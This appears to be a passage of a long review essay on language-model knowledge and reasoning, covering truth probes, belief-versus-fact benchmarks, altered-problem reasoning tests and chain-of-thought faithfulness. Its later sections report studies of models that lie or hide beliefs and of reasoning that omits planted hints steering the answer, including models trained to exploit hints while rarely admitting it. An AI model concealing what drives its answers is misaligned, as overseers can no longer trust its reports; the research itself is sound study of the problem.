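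The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on about 2,000 questions on the same four subjects, with the right answers marked, while the probability measures had no such help. Some of its lead may come from having learned what a right answer to that sort of question looks like. The bus example is some evidence that the probe did not just learn to recognise whatever answer the model favours, which was possible because the right answers in its training were the model's own default answers. In that example the model favoured "BMW", but the probe ranked it fifth out of six.

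### Asking a question or reading a probability

In their grammar study, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models' word probabilities often showed more knowledge than their replies. Hu and Roger Levy had already compared the two measures in 2023 and found that the replies differed more from the probabilities as the question became less like plain next-word prediction.

Gekhman and colleagues found that asking could work better for facts. For every model and subject, the probability of "True" when the model checked an answer was a better guide than the probability of writing that answer. The two findings are compatible, because the probability of a phrase depends on more than whether it is correct. Two sentences in a grammar test may differ by a single word, so most other influences cancel out. But a model may give "Volvo Buses" a low probability only because the same company also has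 a shorter name. Asking the models to rate their certainty as a number worked poorly on these questions.

A model may know more than it writes, so a list of facts obtained by asking it may be incomplete. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's answers on a topic into a browsable database. The paper treats this database as a lower bound on what the model holds, because the wording of the prompts affects which facts the model states. The database records what the model asserts, deliberately including false beliefs, so the truth of its entries has to be checked separately.

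### Right answers that do not carry over

An answer can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a failure they named the reversal curse. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When they then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son was.

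The difficulty disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that has just read that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can easily say who composed it. The model can therefore do the logic, but has trouble retrieving a fact from its parameters when the question reverses the order in which it learned the fact. For the invented facts, reading the model's probabilities did not help either, so this failure differs from the bus example, where only the output was wrong. This failure is also a reason to be careful with any measure that uses one phrasing per question, as Gekhman and colleagues' experiment did to reduce computation. Their definition of knowledge requires a model to rank the answers correctly however someone phrases the question.

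In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported another mismatch between defining a concept and using it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

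Teachers accept a good definition as a sign of understanding because people who can give one can usually apply it too. The models show that it is possible to define a concept correctly without being able to apply it, much as the robot with the red dot could touch its forehead without recognising itself. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may apply concepts more reliably, but we couldn't tell that from their definitions alone.

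### Reading truth from activations

Some researchers have tried to build a more general probe that uses a model's activations to detect whether it takes any given statement to be true. Such a probe could show when a model asserts something that it internally marks as false.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried this in 2023 with 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". About half were true. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about one subject. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. Its probes classified 69% to 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. The highest figures were for an extra set about capitals,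 which overlapped considerably with the set about cities.

Then they changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80% to around 40%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would also score below chance, because it would label the negated sentence true. New probes trained on both the original facts and negated statements about companies reached only 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

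Collin Burns and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 and used no labels at all. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give each of the two a number between 0 and 1. If p₊ is the number for the statement and p₋ the number for its negation, training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term discourages uncertain answers. If a probe always gave 0.5 and 0.5, the first term would be zero but the second would be 0.25, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 would make the second only 0.0001. The formula doesn't depend on which statements are true, yet the method often got more than 80% of them right, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. It got only 62.1% right on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design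 as the GPT and LLaMA models.

Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57% with this method on LLaMA 30b, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had evidently learned to detect negation, which keeps the formula close to its minimum whether or not the statements are true.

Disguising the negations better might fix this, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object to the approach itself. They argue that consistency cannot single out truth, because many other properties meet the same condition. For example, a statement's probabilities of having and lacking the property "true and commonly believed" add up to 1, just as they do for truth. The same holds for "true and easy to check online". Labelled examples do not solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is well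 settled, and most of these are also commonly believed and easy to check. A probe trained on them could have learned any of these properties, and the difference would matter most for disputed claims, where people would most like to know what a model believes.

### Four standards for a belief

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether it makes sense to call what a probe finds a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

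Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model does so well. Reasonable but false beliefs would not count as accurate, partly because it is hard to say what a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet.

To be coherent, a model's representation of what is true must stay the same when the wording changes and be consistent across sentences. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model cannot represent both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as false.

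Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this mainly on practical grounds, since researchers want to read beliefs in areas where they have no labels. They cite some evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who looked in 2023 for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for statements that a city is in a certain country and statements that it is not.

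Use requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast very well by reversing every tip, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own forecasts. A probe might similarly extract accurate answers from a representation that the model does not use as a belief. To test for use, a researcher could take a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain, push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and see whether its recommendation changes. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, altering activations along the direction they had identified and checking whether the model's answers of "True" and "False" got worse.

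We can apply these standards to the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained:

- **Accuracy.** The probe ranked answers better than any measure of the output did. But the questions were hard, and the standard applies to facts the model should know.
- **Coherence.** The experiment did not test other phrasings, negations or related facts. In the bus example, the probe gave 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" and only 0.080 to "Volvo". Volvo Buses is part of Volvo, so if it made the bus, Volvo did too, and the second score should be at least as high.
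- **Uniformity.** The probe worked on four subjects, but its training had covered the same four.
- **Use.** The researchers did not intervene on the activations, and the model went on writing "BMW".

The last point complicates the idea of hidden knowledge, because the more completely a fact is missing from the output, the less evidence there is that the model uses it. The model may use the information in some other task, such as checking answers, but only an intervention could show that. Until then, the finding supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain information about which answer is right, not that the model believes it.

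More recent probes address some of these faults. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three mistaken assumptions in earlier methods and proposes a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. With the third category, the probe doesn't have to label every claim true or false, even those the model may have no information about.

A harder test is whether such methods can find a belief that contradicts what a model says. Researchers usually tell a model to lie and then check whether a detector catches it, but a model following an instruction may only be role-playing. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore used 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief, and confirmed each belief by reading the model's chain of thought and testing the model on new tasks. Cooney compared four detectors: two probes, a method based on word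 probabilities and a judge that read the chain of thought. In a test of 31 models told to lie, all four detectors did better with more capable models. On the models trained to hold a hidden belief, the probes and the probability method did much worse. The judge still reached an accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected for beliefs that are visible in the chain of thought. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

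### Telling what is known from what someone believes

A model can get the facts right and still fail to distinguish a fact from someone's belief about it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tests this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In some tasks the model has to judge whether a statement is true, in others whether a person believes it, and in others what one person knows about another's knowledge.

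Models had the most trouble with a task in which the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o got 98.2% right when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false, and GPT-4 fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. Models did better when the belief was someone else's, averaging 80.7% compared with 54.4% for the user's own.

The published version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models, including some trained for reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o with GPT-4o and later ones. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less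 likely. When the belief was another person's, as in "Mary believes that", the difference was 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

These last figures make the study's title too sweeping. A model that can report Mary's false belief almost as reliably as her true ones can separate belief from fact. The remaining problem is specific to the user's own beliefs. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Someone tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth, instead of answering "10%". Zou takes this as a sign that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the person they are talking to. Another possibility is that the model understood what the user believes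 and was trying to correct it.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, found evidence for this second explanation. They gave the first-person task to ten open models, including several from the newer Qwen 3.5 family, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones. It was 50 points lower on false statements with "vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "seriously doubt". This fits a model that is judging the statement itself, since it is right to doubt a false statement.

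The chains of thought supported the same conclusion. In 42.9% of those sampled, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table gives accuracy on false statements.

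| Expression | No instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but confuse the task with fact-checking. I think this is right for most of the errors. But the correct answer is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%, and telling a model not to check facts may make it more agreeable. They guarded against this in a separate experiment that reduced the attention Llama 3.1 8B paid to the statement while it answered. Its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the statement was true, its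 accuracy on false statements fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not just started saying yes. But the same change did little or nothing for the other nine models, and the study did not include the strongest commercial ones.

An older puzzle from philosophy tests the link between fact and belief without giving the model anything to fact-check. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker conveys a belief in the first half and denies it in the second. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 sentences of this kind on 12 recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary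 sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

The models also took context into account. In one version, a pupil called Robin has to read a line from a worksheet aloud and comment on it, and says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The sentence is no longer absurd, because reading a line aloud does not commit Robin to it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this version than when Robin asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, the increase was only 6 points. A model that had merely memorised "p, but I don't believe that" as a bad string would not have made this distinction.

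Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models worked it out by thinking about the speaker. They used a standard mathematical account of conversation, in which a listener who hears an utterance u estimates the speaker's situation s by

P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P(u | s),

where P(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation s would say u. They obtained the two sides separately, by asking each model what Robin could say in a given situation and what situation Robin could be in, given what she said. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that the gate is closed, but she is still convinced that it is open. The models held that Robin would then say only that the gate is open. Yet when they heard Moore's kind of sentence, they took it to come from a speaker in just this situation, who by their own account would never say it. Switching reasoning on made such mismatches more common.

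The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences and apply it. The models can apply the rule to a pupil with a worksheet, so their knowledge of it is fairly flexible. But like the definition of a rhyme scheme, it did not carry over to a closely related task, which was to say what Robin herself would assert.

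## Reasoning tests with altered problems

Researchers who study reasoning deliberately provoke failures like the one with Moore's sentences. They take a type of problem that a model solves well, keep the steps needed to solve it, and change something else, such as the number base or the order of the alphabet. If the model has learned a general method, its accuracy should not drop.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an answer under conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers, and w includes the number base, which people assume is 10 unless told otherwise. An ordinary test varies x and keeps w fixed, while Wu and colleagues change w and call the result a counterfactual task.

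A drop in accuracy shows that the model's success depended on something the researchers changed. It does not show that the model can't reason, since the model may still do far better than chance on the altered version. The altered version may also be harder or require an extra skill such as counting, or the model may have missed the instruction describing the change. Steady accuracy is ambiguous too, because the training text may contain the altered version. Careful researchers therefore include a much simpler question that a model can answer only if it has understood the change, and they give the same problems to people.

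### Adding in base 9

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Base 9, for example, uses only the digits 0 to 8. In that base, 35 + 16 is 52 rather than 51 as in base 10, because 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine to carry and two left over. To check that GPT-4 understood each base, they also asked it which number comes after a given one.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
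|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Adding, direct answer | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Adding, step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Adding, step by step, after 16 worked examples | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the base explains little of the drop. Difficulty does not explain it well either, because GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 16, which is further from base 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training text probably contains many more examples of them than of base 9.

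With 16 worked examples, however, GPT-4 solved 88% of the base-9 sums (last row of the table), so most of its earlier errors did not come from a lack of competence. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the gap that remained and on the diminishing benefit of further examples.

Other tasks produced similar drops. Wu and colleagues invented a version of the programming language Python in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 74% to 25%. When they rewrote logic problems so that the premises went against common sense, its accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. GPT-4 placed objects on a grid from compass directions correctly 98% of the time, but only 9% when the grid was rotated 180 degrees. Google's PaLM 2 improved from 84% to 91% with the same rotation, so the rotated grid was not too hard for language models in general, and GPT-4's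 drop must have had something to do with how it did the task.

In most tasks, the models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. They did not give the tasks to people, but they suspect that people would also do worse on the altered versions under time pressure and would adapt if they had long enough.

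### Ciphers and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted which changes to a problem would make models do worse. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text. They reasoned that if this shapes everything the model does, it should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

Shift ciphers are a good test of whether a model applies a procedure consistently, because the procedure is the same whatever the message is. Encoding moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and decoding moves them back. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of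 the time when it was not.

The frequency of the task also mattered. People on internet forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and this shift is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is good English and begins with the right letter, so the model may have decoded only part of the message and filled in the rest with plausible text.

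Ciphers also let researchers separate how common a task is from how many steps it takes, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. A model that moves letters one place at a time should find larger shifts harder, while one that relies on memory should do best with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online. The paper describes signs of both memorisation and genuine but error-prone reasoning in the same models, and an effect of the answer's probability on their accuracy.

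McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did much better than earlier models overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

On other tasks, the effect was visible only in how much o1 wrote before answering. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task. McCoy and colleagues also made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". On this version, o1 was clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse, although it had done about equally well at both before.

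### Believable conclusions

Altered content can mislead people too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares two arguments that have the same invalid form. Many people accept that some students write essays because all students read and some people who read also write essays. Far fewer accept that some students are professors because all students read and some people who read are professors. In a 1983 study, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if they found the conclusion believable.

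Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. People and all the models judged arguments more accurately when the logical answer was also the believable one. On easier problems, content made little difference. For example, when told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually concluded that seas are smaller than puddles.

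If people also do worse when premises go against common sense, a similar drop in a model's performance on Wu and colleagues' logic task does not show that the model reasons less well than people do, or in a different way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two sources for the models' bias towards believable conclusions. Models may have copied the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Or the bias may help models predict text, since most of what people write is believable, much as it helps people in everyday situations.

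Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the bias by

CE = ½ [(A_valid,true − A_valid,false) + (A_invalid,false − A_invalid,true)],

where A is accuracy on arguments of each kind, and "true" and "false" refer to the conclusion. CE is 0 if the truth of the conclusion makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the model's verdict. One valid argument with a false conclusion runs: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

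| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

Written reasoning reduced CE from 0.348 to 0.096. It also reduced CE across all ten models in the study, including the newer Qwen3-14B, where CE fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Much of the bias was therefore in the answers that models gave without written reasoning. Some systems use another program to judge the argument. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one in which a language model translates the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem prover decides whether the argument is valid. The content cannot influence the prover, but a good score shows only that the model can translate the sentences.

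The same bias can also hide different mistakes. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They must choose the cards that could show the rule is false. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3, the two symbols in the rule. The task is easier with a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

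Most of the models Lampinen and colleagues tested did clearly better with realistic rules, as did people. But people more often picked the two cards that matched the rule, while models more often picked a card the rule does not apply to, such as the F. The researchers warn that the models' errors depended partly on the scoring method.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale, with 54 open models and 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the model reads a series of letters and must report when a letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to report a match wrongly when the letter appeared recently but not two places earlier. But models also wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Measuring only the effect of the misleading letters would have made the models seem much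 more human than they were.

### The dispute over analogies

The longest argument over altered problems began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu. They compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one kind of problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most problem types, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it.

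In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might have learned letter problems like these from websites that discuss them. They invented an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and used larger steps between letters. For example, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a, because b comes two places after k and a comes two places after r. On four of the six types of problem, GPT-3 was right less than 10% of the time, while 121 students did about as well as before. GPT-3 did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, two tasks in which the solver is given all the letters of the answer.

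Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported similar drops early in 2024, and Webb and colleagues answered both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to find each letter's position by counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly, so the failures might reflect poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It usually wrote code to find the letters' positions and then worked out the analogy itself. It was about as accurate as people, while GPT-4 without code did clearly worse.

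However, Webb and colleagues let the version of GPT-4 that could count with code explain its reasoning too, which it usually did at length, while they had told the version without code to give only its answer. Either change could have produced the improvement. The comparison does show that GPT-4 could solve these problems when it could use code and explain its reasoning, and the shuffled alphabet makes it very unlikely that it had memorised the answers. GPT-4's errors also resembled people's in that 46% of them followed a different but reasonable rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

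Later that year, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) published a larger study with more kinds of problem, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On the simplest letter problems, across all alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a made-up alphabet, so they had some grasp of its order. People also did poorly on harder problems, which left less room for a difference between them and the models. With one added complication, such as a longer string, people scored 36% and GPT-3 33%.

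Lewis and Mitchell also altered digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one blank for the solver to fill in. In the original problems, the blank was always at the bottom right. They moved it to random positions or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Accuracy on digit matrices | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
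| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

In a separate check, GPT-4 found the blank in all nine possible positions, so it had not overlooked it. Counting through an alphabet cannot explain this drop. A simpler explanation is that the models write from left to right. When the blank comes last, the answer continues the pattern, but when it comes earlier, the model has to go back and fill a gap. If this is right, the models' ability depended heavily on the layout, but they may still have grasped the rule behind the digits.

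The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy. In Webb and colleagues' original data, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. It was correct in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. In Lewis and Mitchell's own test, people showed no such effect.

Lewis and Mitchell did not test written reasoning or reasoning models, so neither side has refuted the other. GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar analogies when it could work through them in writing and had a way to count, but its immediate answers depended on details that made little difference to people. Webb and colleagues agree that scores alone cannot explain how models solve analogies, and point to research on the models' internal mechanisms.

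### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also alter a problem by making it longer without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

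Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. The models that answered directly did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

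Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named the model Claude Opus as its co-author. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat for three, but the scoring had counted these cases as failures by the models. The reply also blamed output limits for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, since some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. Models could write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs when asked for one.

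The reply is right about the impossible puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for ten discs takes around 10,000 tokens. The models could write up to 64,000, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at ten discs. The reply's limit was much lower because it assumed that the model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step. A correct program is also weak evidence of reasoning here, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise.

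Small slips could account for more of the failures. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.999 and m = 1,023, this is about 0.36, so a model could use the right procedure and still usually make at least one mistake. But slips cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the tower with five discs almost every time yet failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings of this size are rare in training text, which would make this another effect of familiarity.

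### Reasoning in late 2026

Most of the models in these disputes are now old, and performance has changed a lot. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A more direct successor to the tests with altered problems is ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out for itself what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%.

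By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is another example of how test conditions affect how much of a model's ability a test reveals.

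Models have also solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson notes that the proof has a version for the proof checker Lean. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

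These results refute the broadest sceptical conclusion, that language models succeed only on problems like those in their training text. Hodel and West had good evidence for a similar conclusion about GPT-3, but a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. The results also mean that *The Illusion of Thinking* is not evidence of a lasting limit on reasoning models. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, and these models can now produce such proofs, even if a checker helps them find their mistakes.

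Later successes do not show that the narrower findings were mistaken. GPT-4 did decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. We also cannot tell from the later successes whether the newest models have lost this bias or only compensate for it with more work.

Progress has also been clearest where a computer can check the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all the models were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Both leading models have successors, so this result too may be out of date.

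A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and the result is the same whether the model found a deep connection to another field or tried many combinations of known techniques until one worked. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on roughly one in eleven. The failed attempts might reveal more about its methods than the successes do, just as GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse revealed more about how it decoded ciphers than a correct answer would have.

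High scores also make the altered-problem design less useful. If a model solves both versions every time, there is no drop in accuracy to interpret, and researchers can't distinguish a general method from a large collection of special ones that covers both versions. They can look for harder variants, or compare how much the model writes on each version, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1. But a longer chain of thought shows only that a problem took more work. To learn how the model solved it, researchers have to rely on its written reasoning, which may not be faithful, or examine its activations.

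## What models say about their own reasoning and states

Researchers can ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) recommend doing much more of this, in long conversations where the model works out what the researcher does not yet understand and fits its explanations to that. They acknowledge that the approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one.

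A cooperative model can be wrong about itself too, since it may only be repeating what people typically write about themselves.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly check whether a chain of thought is faithful unless they know what produced the answer, which is usually what they are trying to find out. They get around this by introducing a known cause themselves.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influences their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that models often wrote reasoning that rationalised the wrong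 answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also studied training that rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this. The models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,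 and the number of parameters explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

The rates also depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements, and Young used two. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgement and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

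| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
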